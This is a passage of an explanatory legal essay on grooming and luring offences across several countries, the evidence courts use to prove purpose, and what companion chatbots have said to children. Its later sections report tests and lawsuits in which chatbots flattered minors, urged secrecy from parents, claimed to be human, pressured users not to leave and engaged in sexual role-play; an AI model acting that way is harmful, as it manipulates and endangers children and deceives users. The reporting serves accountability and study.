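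Courts have disagreed about whether messages alone can be a substantial step. In *United States v. Gladish* (2008), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a man who had held explicit chats with an officer posing as a 14-year-old girl, because he had made no concrete plan to meet her. Other federal appeals courts have been more willing to accept messages as enough. Legare's chats might not have amounted to an attempt under the reasoning in *Gladish*.

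Several states have recently passed grooming laws. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Grooming of a child for sexual activity*, in the state's code as of August 2026, comes closest to listing the behaviours that worry people about chatbots. Its examples of grooming include gifts or attention intended to gain a child's trust or create "emotional dependence", and acts intended to isolate a child from family or friends. But these count only as part of a series of acts intended to entice or condition the child for sexual activity or for sexual images. The list helps a jury recognise grooming, but prosecutors must still prove its purpose.

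The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 12* (2026) goes a little further. One intention that can make a pattern of grooming criminal is to use authority over a minor to form an "intimate or secretive relationship". Read alone, that could cover a teacher with no sexual aim, but the act counts behaviour as grooming only if it is aimed at drawing a minor into "sexual conduct or exploitation". The act does not define exploitation, so a prosecutor might try to read the word broadly, though the offence's full name, grooming of a minor for a sexual offense, makes that difficult.

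Minnesota's rule is narrower. Under the felony described in the Minnesota House's *Grooming a minor established as a felony and other education provisions*, in force since August 2026, the adult must express a desire or intention to engage in sexual conduct with a child. The adult must also deliberately build a false relationship of trust to manipulate the child into that conduct. An adult who never expresses such a desire or intention does not commit this offence.

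Kentucky's 2026 law covers an adult who manipulates a minor or wins the minor's trust to form an emotional bond, with the aim of making sexual conduct easier, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky Secretary of State to hold ceremonial signing for child grooming law*. Scioto Post's *Ohio Enacts Law Targeting Grooming Behavior Toward Minors* reports that Ohio's law similarly requires a pattern of conduct and an intention to entice, coerce or solicit the child into sexual activity. In 2025, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 97* added grooming to the existing offence of indecent behaviour with juveniles, which requires an intention to arouse or gratify sexual desire. In Louisiana, not knowing the child's age is not a defence.

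The table compares the offences whose wording differs most. A "further step" is anything, other than a meeting, that prosecutors must prove in addition to a single communication or act and its purpose.

| Law | What the adult must be aiming at | Sexual content required? | Meeting required? | Further step required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, s. 172.1 | Facilitating a listed offence, usually a sexual one | No | No | No |
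| England, s. 15 | A sexual offence against the child | No | Yes, or travel or an arrangement to meet | Earlier contact with the child |
| England, s. 15A | Sexual gratification | Yes, or an attempt to draw a sexual reply | No | No |
| Victoria, s. 49M | Facilitating the child's involvement in a sexual offence | No | No | No |
| Queensland, s. 218B | Facilitating procurement for a sexual act, or exposure to indecent matter | No | No | No |
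| Australia, s. 474.27 | Making it easier to procure the child for sexual activity | No | No | No |
| Australia, s. 474.25C (Carly's Law) | Harm to the child, or sexual activity | No | No | No, but the act must be preparation or planning |
| US, § 2422(b) | Persuading the child into criminal sexual activity | Not expressly | Not expressly | Successful persuasion, or a substantial step towards it |
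| Wisconsin, s. 948.072 | Sexual activity with the child, or sexual images | No | No | A series of acts |
| Wyoming, s. 6-2-321 | Sexual conduct or exploitation | No | No | A pattern of grooming |
| Minnesota | Future sexual conduct with the child | Yes, an expressed desire or intention | No | A deliberate pattern of building false trust |

Suppose a man tells a 13-year-old that nobody else understands her and that she should keep their talks secret. His purpose is to abuse her later. In Canada, Victoria or Queensland he has already committed the offence, and one message could be enough. In Wisconsin he has probably committed it once he has sent several. In England he has not yet committed either of the two offences in the table, and in Minnesota he does not commit the offence until he expresses what he wants. A man who sends the same words only because he is lonely is not guilty under any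 of these laws.

### The argument over punishing preparation

The case for these offences is clearest when the police learn that a man has spent three months winning a child's trust in order to abuse her. Hardly anyone thinks they should wait until he suggests a meeting, because he has already chosen to commit a grave crime and begun to carry out his plan.

A purpose requirement also gives fairer warning than the tendency test. An adult may honestly misjudge what his community would find corrupting, but he will usually know whether he is befriending a child in order to abuse her. Louis Kelly, a Kentucky prosecutor, defended his state's bill on similar grounds. He called it "an intent statute", according to News From The States, and said its drafters had taken care to protect adults who talk to young people in good faith.

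One objection is that such laws punish thoughts. Two swimming teachers might each praise a shy pupil, remember her birthday and give her a lift home. If one of them is grooming her, he may be committing a crime in Victoria while his colleague is not, and the only difference is their purpose. Fish answered in *Legare* that neither the conduct nor the purpose is enough on its own. A man who fantasises about a pupil and never acts on it has not committed luring. This is correct, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the act that completes the crime may otherwise be lawful.

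A purpose can change what someone is doing to another person. A host who pours a guest a third whisky is being hospitable, unless he means to rob the guest once the guest is drunk. Similarly, if a teacher gives two pupils the same birthday card but is grooming one of them, he is deceiving that pupil about what sort of relationship they have, and her card is part of the deception.

This answer justifies punishing a guilty teacher but doesn't protect an innocent one from a mistaken jury. Some legislatures therefore require an observable act. Section 15 in England requires a step towards a meeting. An older Wisconsin offence, using a computer to facilitate a child sex crime, requires proof of an act other than computer messages. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's notes on that offence, driving through a girl's neighbourhood satisfied the requirement, but sending webcam video did not. The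 drawback of such rules is that the police may have to wait while the grooming continues.

A second objection is that these acts are too far removed from any abuse. Luring is complete as soon as the message arrives, even if the child then blocks the man or he decides not to go further. Courts can at least take a change of mind into account at sentencing. In *R v Bredal* (2024), an Australian case summarised by the Judicial Commission of NSW, the offender avoided serving time in prison partly because he had voluntarily stopped grooming.

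The offence is furthest from actual harm when the "child" is a police officer, since the messages put nobody in danger. The court in *Rampley v R* (2010), another case in the guide, said that the mistake does not make the adult less blameworthy, and that police stings are necessary because many real children never report what happened. The first point is persuasive. The second concerns detection rather than blame, but it is a good argument because the crime depends on secrecy.

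### The 2023 sentencing decision

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Bertrand Marchand* (2023) gives some support to each side. Two men who had pleaded guilty to luring challenged the mandatory minimum sentences for the offence, which were a year in prison when prosecutors used the more serious procedure and six months under the less serious one. Maxime Bertrand Marchand was 22 when he met a 13-year-old girl. He stayed in touch with her on social media for two years and had illegal intercourse with her four times. H.V., a 52-year-old school principal, had sent sexual texts to his 16-year-old niece for ten days.

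By six to one, the court struck down both minimums as cruel and unusual punishment. The majority accepted that neither was grossly excessive for the two men themselves. But Canadian courts must also consider other offenders whom a law could foreseeably cover, and Justice Martin described two:

- A young teacher with bipolar disorder texts a 15-year-old pupil about homework during a manic episode, turns the conversation to sex, and meets the pupil that evening for sexual touching. She never does it again. Martin thought that 30 days in jail, served intermittently, would be right for the luring.
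- An 18-year-old asks his 17-year-old girlfriend for an explicit photograph, intending to forward it to a friend, and then does so. This is luring because his text was meant to facilitate the distribution of child pornography. Martin would have given him a conditional discharge, with six months of probation and no time in jail.

The second case counts as luring because the section lists 20 further offences, it applies to every means of telecommunication, and one message can be enough. Few people would think of such a case when they hear the word. The penalties had also become out of proportion. Exposing oneself to a child carried a minimum of 30 days under the less serious procedure, while texting a child to make that offence easier carried at least six months.

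The decision also weakens part of the reasoning in *Legare*. In 2009 the court relied on the purpose requirement to limit a very broad offence. In 2023 Alberta's government argued that this requirement was narrow, and the majority disagreed. Proof of purpose screens out innocent people, but an adult can form the purpose on impulse, without planning or grooming, and without much understanding of what he is doing. Martin cited a 27-year-old offender with a mental age of about nine, whose victim was 13.

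Justice Côté, dissenting on the minimum sentences, thought the majority had been far too lenient with the hypothetical teacher, who had exploited a position of trust. In her view, acting on impulse did not automatically make the teacher less blameworthy.

The majority still treated luring as a serious crime. They raised Bertrand Marchand's sentence for it from five months to twelve and ordered him to serve it after his sentence for the sexual contact, rather than at the same time. They held that the trial judge had failed to see that he had groomed the girl. The objection about breadth thus succeeded against the fixed penalties but left the offence intact. That helps a marginal offender at sentencing, but not someone who thinks his conduct should not have been a crime at all.

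The majority's main reply to the objection about distance was that luring is harmful in itself. Martin wrote that grooming can do damage without ending in a sexual act, because it gives the offender power over the child. She described victims who blamed themselves, could no longer trust people or withdrew from their families. If she is right, the harm may begin well before any attempt at a further offence, at least when there is a real child.

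This reply suggests that the purpose test may be incomplete. If manipulation and isolation injure a child, some of the injury might occur whatever the manipulator wanted, so a legislature concerned about that injury would have reason to consider the messages' effects as well as the sender's purpose. The Supreme Court of Canada did not extend the offence in this way, and purpose remains an element of luring. The court's evidence of harm also came from research on sexual abuse and from cases of sexual exploitation, so it does not show how much harm flattery and secrecy do on their own.

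## How courts prove purpose from innocent-looking messages

Adults who groom children seldom write down why they are being kind. Without a confession, prosecutors rely on circumstantial evidence, which means asking a judge or jury to infer the accused's purpose from what he did. In Canada that inference has to be the only reasonable one. As the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia's *R. v. Roberts* (2024) explains, a court cannot convict if the evidence also supports a reasonable explanation other than guilt. (The judge in that luring case acquitted because she was not sure the accused was the man in the group chat, so she did not have to decide what the man wanted.)

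If a court had only the man's two messages to the 13-year-old, about being understood and keeping secrets, it would struggle to rule out that he was just lonely, so prosecutors look for more evidence.

### Evidence inside and outside the messages

The table lists the most obvious evidence that prosecutors look for. All of it can have an innocent explanation, and some of it does not appear in the messages.

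| Evidence | Where it is found | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Age gap | The child often gives her age in the messages; the adult's real age usually has to come from elsewhere | He is her coach or a family friend |
| Lies about identity | The lie is in the messages, but the proof that it is a lie is not | Many people lie about themselves online |
| Requests for secrecy | In the messages | He is embarrassed, or planning a surprise |
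| Gifts | Promised in the messages; receipts and the gifts themselves are outside them | It is her birthday |
| Move to a private channel | The suggestion is in the messages; the rest is on another app | The other app works better |
| Escalation | In the messages, if someone reads them in order | Most friendships grow more personal |
| Searches and saved files | Outside the messages, on his devices | Curiosity, or research for work |
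| Conduct towards other children | Outside the messages, in other children's phones and testimony | He teaches, so he writes to many pupils |

Even evidence that seems to be in the messages may depend on facts outside them. Craig Legare's claim to be 17 looks ordinary for a chat forum, and a reader would have to check his date of birth to know it was false.

Searches and saved files are useful evidence of purpose because the adult did not intend them for the child. His messages will sound kind whether or not he means well, since grooming works through kindness. His conduct towards other children can help to rule out loneliness as the motive. If he has sent the same compliments to six 13-year-old girls and to no adults, it is harder to believe that he only wanted company.

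Outside evidence may lead a jury to convict someone because of the kind of person he seems to be. Canadian judges disagreed about this risk in *R. v. DeSutter* (2025), a sexual exploitation case. Robert DeSutter, who was interested in magic, had pretended to saw two teenagers in half with a cardboard saw. Prosecutors had to prove that the act was sexual. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, police had found a USB stick at his home with images of females, some of them undressed, in similar scenes. The trial judge excluded the images as too prejudicial and acquitted him. In December 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the acquittals by three to two and ordered a new trial. The majority largely adopted the reasons of an appeal judge who would have admitted the images.

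DeSutter was not charged with grooming, but the case posed a similar difficulty. The same performance could have been a magic trick or a sexual act, and the USB stick may have held the best evidence of which it was.

### R. v. W.W.

In November 2025 the same court, the Supreme Court of Canada, considered an intention to groom more directly in *R. v. W.W.* The accused, a 52-year-old man, had sent sexual messages and videos to a friend's 15-year-old daughter, who had been helping him look after his horse. Prosecutors charged him with an offence closely related to luring, which is sending sexually explicit material to a child under 16 for the purpose of facilitating a sexual offence. They could not have brought this charge without the explicit material.

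The trial judge accepted that W.W. had sent the material and knew the girl's age, but acquitted him. Hill (2025) explains in *Sex assault appeal focuses on definition of mens rea* that only about a tenth of his messages to her had survived. The judge thought most of the messages were between casual and flirtatious, and that W.W. had not pressured or manipulated the girl. The judge reasoned that W.W. might only have been flirting, which left a reasonable doubt about his purpose.

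The Court of Appeal for Ontario replaced the acquittal with a conviction, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The trial judge had treated flirting and grooming as alternatives, although an adult can use flirting to groom. He had also required proof that W.W. intended to commit the sexual offence himself, which is unnecessary under the definition of facilitating in *Legare*.

Justice Kasirer, speaking for the Supreme Court, also objected to the word "flirtatious". He called it a "serious mischaracterization" of sexualised contact between a 52-year-old man and a child, because it could make the man's conduct seem merely playful. The court agreed with the Court of Appeal that the only reasonable inference was that the man intended to groom her.

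That inference rested on the explicit messages and videos, and on W.W.'s stated desire to sexually assault the girl. Such evidence makes the milder messages fairly easy to interpret, so the decision offers far less help to a court that has only the milder ones.

### Ordinary messages in context

*R. v. Marshman* (2026), from the Court of Appeal for Ontario, comes a little closer to that situation because 80% of the messages were not sexual. Mark Marshman, 60, had posted a sexual advertisement on a site for adults. A detective replied, posing as a 14-year-old girl, and they wrote to each other every day for nearly seven weeks. They discussed sport, Marshman's motorcycle and his work. The exchange became overtly sexual after three weeks. Police arrested Marshman when he arrived at a park to meet the girl.

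Marshman said he had believed he was role-playing with an adult, and the trial judge thought this might be true. In April 2026, the appeal judges set aside his acquittals, entered findings of guilt, and ordered a new trial limited to sentencing and whether the police had entrapped him.

On the luring charges, Justice Trotter held that the trial judge had concentrated too much on what Marshman meant to do at the park, because the luring was complete before he got there. On separate charges of writing child pornography, Trotter criticised the judge for a "piecemeal approach" that looked for a reference to the girl's age in each sexual message. She had said at the start that she was 14 and repeated it six times, which affected the meaning of everything Marshman wrote to her afterwards.

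Without the sexual messages, the evidence would still have included the advertisement, a suggestion of an overnight trip to a baseball game, and a remark that she was freer to talk at school, away from her parents. That is suspicious, but a court would probably have found more than one reasonable explanation for it.

### The Queensland appeal

An Australian case shows in unusual detail how judges infer purpose from conduct. In the Queensland Court of Appeal's *R v Bartkowski* (2021), Scott Bartkowski admitted everything he had done and disputed only his intent. He was 39 and had answered an online advertisement from a police officer posing as the mother of a 14-year-old girl. A jury convicted him of using electronic communication with intent to procure a child under 16 for a sexual act. In this offence, "procure" means to knowingly entice or recruit someone for sexual exploitation.

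Bartkowski's lawyer argued that his client had been willing to take part but had not tried to entice anyone. His 11 supporting points included that Bartkowski had used a site for adults, that the advertisement gave no age, that he never spoke to the girl or asked to meet her, and that he named sexual acts only when the "mother" pressed him. Prosecutors listed nine points against him, including that he had sent an explicit photograph with his first reply, kept the same tone after learning the girl's age, wrote again whenever the conversation went quiet, and turned up at the meeting place.

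Justice Morrison went through the exchange in 20 steps, comparing what the officer had said with Bartkowski's replies. For much of it, Bartkowski did little more than agree, but several times he went further than the officer had, suggesting ways to ease an inexperienced and nervous girl into sexual activity. Morrison concluded that Bartkowski was trying to entice her, and the court dismissed the appeal. Morrison also rejected the view that the law always requires more than passive agreement, because a child may be susceptible to quiet or indirect persuasion.

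This is a sensible way to look for purpose, because someone who only goes along with a plan has less reason to improve it. Anyone with a chatbot's logs could similarly check whether the child or the software first suggested keeping a secret, but finding out whether the software was pursuing anything would take tests of its goals. Like the Canadian cases, *Bartkowski* also involved explicit content from an early stage.

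### When prosecutors fail to prove purpose

Explicit content does not guarantee a conviction. Webster (2025), in *Former Kelowna high school teacher not guilty of child luring*, reports the acquittal of Jeffrey Jennens in British Columbia. Jennens had sent a former student Instagram messages with sexual comments about the student's body. In another message, he said that he had been thinking these things without saying them, and that he would not act on them. Prosecutors argued that this message showed he intended to facilitate a future offence.

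Jennens testified that he had been trying to teach the student a lesson about posting sexualised photographs. He said he had been drinking and had panicked when the student stopped replying. Judge Heinrichs found "some sense" in this explanation, though she thought it was not entirely consistent. It left her with a reasonable doubt about his purpose, and she acquitted him in May 2025.

The Supreme Court of Canada decided *W.W.* six months later, and a judge might now be less receptive to such a story. But prosecutors must still prove purpose. If Jennens really might have been giving a clumsy lecture, he might not have been trying to make any sexual offence easier.

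A grooming charge in Victoria failed at an earlier stage, according to Slades & Parsons' *Successful Grooming Dispute Without Conviction*. The firm defended the accused, so this is one side's account. A 21-year-old had exchanged Snapchat messages for about four months with someone seven years younger. The messages began harmlessly, became sexual, and ended with an explicit video. The defence argued that the prosecution had not identified the sexual conduct he was allegedly facilitating, and that enjoying the messages themselves was not grooming. Snapchat had deleted the video, and the messages were not on his phone. The defence persuaded the magistrate, and the prosecution substituted a lesser charge of using a communications service to cause offence.

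Both prosecutions failed even though the messages had become openly sexual. A case based only on compliments and secrets would be even harder to prove.

### Whether people can recognise grooming in advance

If grooming looked different from ordinary kindness, courts could infer purpose from the pattern of behaviour alone. *Identification of Red Flag Child Sexual Grooming Behaviors* tested whether it does. Jeglic, Winters and Johnson surveyed 411 American adults who had been sexually abused as children and 502 who had not. The first group described their abuser's behaviour, and the second described the behaviour of a man they had spent a lot of time with before they were 18, such as a relative, family friend, teacher or coach.

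Out of the 42 behaviours in the researchers' model of grooming, the abused group reported an average of 13.7 and the other group 6.8. A perfectly ordinary uncle or coach could therefore be expected to show six or seven. The gap also varied a great deal from one behaviour to another:

| Behaviour | Reported by abused group | Reported by non-abused group |
|---|---|---|
| Being charming or likeable | 72% | 75% |
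| Joining in childlike activities | 36% | 30% |
| Compliments | 51% | 40% |
| Giving the child attention | 58% | 30% |
| Telling the child she is loved or special | 37% | 16% |
| Encouraging secrets | 32% | 3% |
| Separating the child from friends and family | 29% | 2% |

Flattery is thus very weak evidence of abuse. Secrecy and isolation look like much stronger evidence, which partly supports legislators who worry about chatbots that encourage them. But the researchers left secrets out of their list of early warning signs because their model places secrecy after the abuse. Isolation was on the list, but about seven in ten of the abused group did not report it.

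The survey also worded its questions differently for the two groups. It asked survivors what their abuser might have done to isolate them, and asked everyone else how the man had met and spent time with them. Someone who knows a man was an abuser may well see a trip to the cinema as isolation.

Newer studies have found grooming behaviours in nearly every case of abuse. Jeglic and Kaylor's *Sexual Grooming Behaviors of Females Who Perpetrate Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) covers 96 adults who were abused by women in childhood. All of them recognised at least one behaviour from the model, and they recognised 16 on average. A 2026 study of 918 survivors, summarised in NCAC's bibliography *The Manipulation (Grooming) of Victims of Child Sexual Abuse*, also reports grooming in almost all cases. But both studies surveyed only survivors, so they cannot show how common the same behaviour is among harmless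 adults.

Experiments on whether people can foresee abuse from grooming behaviour have produced mixed results. In Winters and Jeglic's *I knew it all along* (2016), 525 students read a description of a man's behaviour with a child. Those whose version included grooming rated the chance that he would abuse the child at about 30 out of 100, instead of 20. Isolation and touching worried them most. The same researchers then gave 393 students one of six descriptions, five of which included grooming, and the students' ratings did not differ between the descriptions (Winters and Jeglic, *Stages of Sexual Grooming*, 2016).

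Behaviour looks much more suspicious to people who already know the outcome. Scurich, Güney and Dietz (2022), in *Hindsight bias in assessing child sexual abuse*, asked 371 adults eligible for jury service to rate five interactions between an adult and children. Their ratings of how likely the behaviour was to indicate abuse doubled in hindsight, even among people trained to spot abuse. A second experiment, which randomly assigned 159 people to judge with or without hindsight, found a similar doubling.

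Jurors in a grooming trial are in a somewhat different position. Nobody has told them as a fact that the accused is an abuser, and the judge will tell them to presume him innocent. But they know that police arrested him and prosecutors think he is guilty, so they don't read his messages as the child's mother might have at the time.

### Automated detection

Software that scans chats for grooming can miss it when the messages look innocent. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) examines language models that estimate how risky a conversation is. The models gave high-risk conversations much lower scores when the adult used indirect or coded language.

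Most earlier research sorted whole chats into grooming and not grooming, which is an easier task. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) criticises this approach as inadequate for prevention. A complete chat may include the explicit messages at the end, when a warning is of limited use to the child.

Another weakness is that developers have relied heavily on training chats from internet stings, in which an adult plays the child. Real victims, police officers and other decoys write differently, so a model that does well on these chats may do worse with real children. A high accuracy score on such data would not show that software can identify a groomer from his first friendly messages.

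### A base-rate example

Most adults who are friendly to children are not abusing them, and this would limit even a much better detector, human or automated. The share of such relationships that are abusive is called the base rate, and the following invented figures show why it matters.

Suppose 1 relationship in 200 is abusive, and a grooming-like pattern appears in 80% of abusive relationships and 10% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 relationships, 50 are abusive, and 40 of those show the pattern. The other 9,950 are harmless, but 995 of them also show it. Of the 1,035 relationships with the pattern, only 40, or about 4%, are abusive.

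Seeing this pattern raises the probability of abuse from 0.5% to about 4%, which is reason enough for a mother to ask who has been writing to her daughter. But it is far from enough to send someone to prison, because about 96 of every 100 people convicted on the pattern alone would be innocent.

Different assumptions change the figure, but the pattern still does not prove abuse. If 1 relationship in 20 were abusive, about 30% of relationships with the pattern would be abusive. Choosing a rarer behaviour does not help much either. In the survey by Jeglic and colleagues, 29% of the abused group and 2% of the other group reported being separated from friends and family. If those rates held generally and 1 relationship in 200 were abusive, only about 7% of the adults who isolated a child would be abusers.

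Defendants are not a random sample of friendly adults. The police usually have a reason to investigate, so the proportion of abusers among defendants is presumably much higher than 1 in 200. But that reason, such as an explicit photograph or another child's complaint, is itself evidence, and prosecutors should put it before the court, where the defence can challenge it. If the police had no reason except the pattern, the original arithmetic still applies.

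Much more evidence would be needed to convict. Suppose that a conviction required 95% confidence (courts do not set a number). In the original example, the pattern is eight times as common in abusive relationships as in harmless ones. To reach 95% after taking the pattern into account, the rest of the evidence would have to be more than 470 times as likely if the accused were an abuser as if he were not. A few more compliments would not be strong enough evidence, but a search history or a plan to meet the child in secret might be.

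Prosecutors therefore have to prove purpose separately from the pattern. Under the rule on circumstantial evidence, a court must consider reasonable alternatives, such as the 995 harmless relationships. If a jury could infer purpose from attention and secrecy alone, the purpose requirement would no longer protect the adults in those relationships, and some of them would go to prison for befriending a lonely child.

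## What companion chatbots have said to children, and why

In *R. v. W.W.*, the judges had only about a tenth of the man's messages to the girl. The operator of a companion chatbot may hold every message but rarely publishes them, so most of the public evidence comes from adults who posed as children to see what the software would write. Lawsuits add more examples, some allegedly from real children, but no court has found those allegations true.

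### A test with accounts registered to children

The most detailed test for grooming is *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative. It tested Character.AI, where users create characters and publish them for other people to talk to. Adult researchers set up accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they picked ten characters that the child might like and that had at least 5,000 interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age in the first five minutes. They then held longer conversations with the 26 characters that offered ideas of their own and asked about the user.

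In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Harmful replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

The 296 replies in the top row belong to a category that covers kissing and simulated sex as well as excessive praise and offers of gifts. The researchers counted hiding the relationship as grooming and keeping other secrets as manipulation. The totals therefore don't show how often flattery or secrecy appeared without anything sexual.

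A chatbot character presented as a 34-year-old art teacher offered a 12-year-old girl a private lesson, swore her to secrecy and then admitted to romantic feelings for her. Two other conversations contained nothing sexual. In one, a superhero character told a lonely 14-year-old boy that he didn't need anyone else's approval. In the other, a 13-year-old girl mentioned that only two friends had come to her birthday party, and a character based on Eeyore insisted that they had come to mock her.

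In at least three of the published conversations, including the art teacher's, the platform's filter blocked a sexual message after letting through the flirting or declarations of love that led up to it. A filter that looks for explicit content can miss this earlier stage, as can a grooming law that requires explicit language.

Although no children took part, the test is good evidence of what Character.AI allowed in 2025, because the software had the child's age from both the account and the conversation and had no way of detecting that an adult was typing. It is a poor guide to what a typical child saw there, mainly because real children might not type the same things. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, chose some characters, such as "Enticed Stepsister", that were unlikely to keep to harmless topics, and dropped the duller characters after 15 minutes. ParentsTogether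 Action also gives no total number of replies, so nobody can work out what share were harmful.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six popular apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell. Two of them judged whether each reply was manipulative.

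In five of the six apps, 37.4% of the chatbots' replies to users who were leaving were manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the chatbot by going. Others hinted that the chatbot had something more to tell the user, or described it physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

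The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people in the conversation. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot built for the study for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average after the neutral reply, and for 98 seconds after a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. The other manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one.

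Curiosity and anger helped to explain why people went on writing, but guilt did not. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, since people feel little obligation to a stranger after 15 minutes. A child who has confided in the same character for months might well feel guiltier about leaving. The experiment involved only adults and a single conversation, so it cannot show whether this is true.

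### Simulated teenagers

In 2025 Common Sense Media worked with Stanford Brainstorm, a mental health group, to test companion apps. Its report, *AI Companions Decoded*, says the testers easily got around age restrictions and Character.AI's protections for teenagers, and encountered harmful sexual role-play.

Newer tests use software to play the child. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote the opening scenarios, and a simulated teenager talked to a chatbot for up to 20 exchanges. The simulator wrote each message in response to the chatbot's last reply. This is an improvement on a fixed script, which cannot adapt if a chatbot unexpectedly asks the child to keep a secret. *SAFE-Teen* concerns mental health, so it is not direct evidence about grooming, but researchers could use the same design to measure how often a chatbot is the first to suggest secrecy.

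### Kentucky's complaint

On 8 January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, and its two founders. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the case the first state action against an AI chatbot. The suit is civil and relies partly on consumer protection law, so Coleman does not have to prove that anyone meant to groom a child.

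Kentucky Attorney General Coleman alleges in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) that the company designed its chatbots to seem human and that they contradict its on-screen disclaimers by claiming to be real people. He also repeats allegations from lawsuits by the families of two children who died by suicide. The families allege that a chatbot encouraged 14-year-old Sewell Setzer to engage only with it, and that 13-year-old Juliana Peralta withdrew from friends and family after she began using the app.

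The January version of the complaint blacked out many details. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October, which Horwitz (2026) described for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The examples he reported concern encouragement of self-harm and starvation, which is grave but does not resemble grooming. He noted that the circumstances of the conversations are unclear. The filing does not give every user's age, though Kentucky alleges that at least some were children.

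Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but it has said it prioritises users' safety. In a reply to the lawsuit that WKMS (2026) carried in January, the company promised to "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety". Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, told Reuters it had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Both companies settled the Setzer family's lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in January 2026, so its allegations never went to trial.

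### The bankruptcy notice

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale would have to deal with child safety and privacy. They wrote that investigations had found possible violations, including minors' exposure to sexual content and misleading claims about safety. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that their notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection. The attorneys general had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company, and only Kentucky had sued it.

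Some of their press releases were less guarded. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) states as fact that chatbots posed as adults and encouraged children to hide content from their parents. Oregon's attorney general refers to the company's "failure to protect kids" in the state Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026). These are the views of public officials who may yet sue, not a court's findings.

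The notice also cites a test by two consumer groups. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between the two of them. The character did not ask the user to hide anything, but its promise of confidentiality could still encourage a child to confide in software instead of an adult. The promise was also misleading, because the company stores the conversations.

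Character.AI has responded to its critics mainly by changing its product. In November 2025 it removed open-ended chat for users under 18. It called this and related measures "extraordinary steps for our company", as quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The attorneys general replied that the restriction works only if the company knows that a user is a minor. The restriction also doesn't cover Stories, a feature in which users set up scenarios between characters, and a new owner could remove it.

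The Character.ai platform may soon have a new owner. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, at over $32 million. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

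### West Virginia's suit against Snap

West Virginia's attorney general sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, on 5 November 2026. Most of the case concerns other parts of Snapchat, but some of it concerns My AI, a chatbot Snap gave all users in April 2023. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that the state relies partly on tests that *The Washington Post* described. In one, the chatbot allegedly told a user who claimed to be 15 how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. The state also alleges that in reported tests My AI claimed to be a real man of 25 and proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old. The attorney general's announcement included no response from Snap, and the state has not proved any of these claims in court.

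In another alleged conversation, a tester posing as a 12-year-old said she was going to meet a 31-year-old man, and My AI offered tips for making her first sexual encounter romantic. If the account is accurate, the chatbot was making abuse by someone else more likely. That would still not be luring under *Legare* without a purpose behind the advice.

### Sorting the behaviour by grooming stage

The table sorts the recorded behaviour into the five stages that Winters and colleagues identified. All of this behaviour appeared in the ParentsTogether Action test. The study of goodbyes also recorded pressure not to leave, though not in conversations with children.

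| Stage | Non-sexual behaviour | Sexual or romantic behaviour | What a chatbot cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | None | None | Look for a vulnerable child |
| Gaining access and isolating the child | Turning a child against her friends; planning to run away with him; asking to move to a "private" chat | None distinct from later stages | Be alone with the child in person |
| Building trust | Praise; promises always to be there; claims to be human | Flirting; declarations of love | Give real gifts |
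| Desensitising | None | Sexual role-play; reassurance about the age gap | Touch the child |
| Keeping control afterwards | Encouraging secrets from parents; guilt at leaving; messages urging the child to return | Hiding a romantic relationship from parents | Conceal physical abuse it has committed |

Choosing a victim is the only stage of grooming that is entirely missing, because a companion chatbot answers whoever opens the app. Kentucky alleges that Character Technologies designed characters to entice children, but that would be a choice by the company. Of the 24 behaviours in the grooming model that can occur without sexual content, nine concern choosing a victim, so at most 15 could have a counterpart in a chatbot. Some of those 15 require a physical presence.

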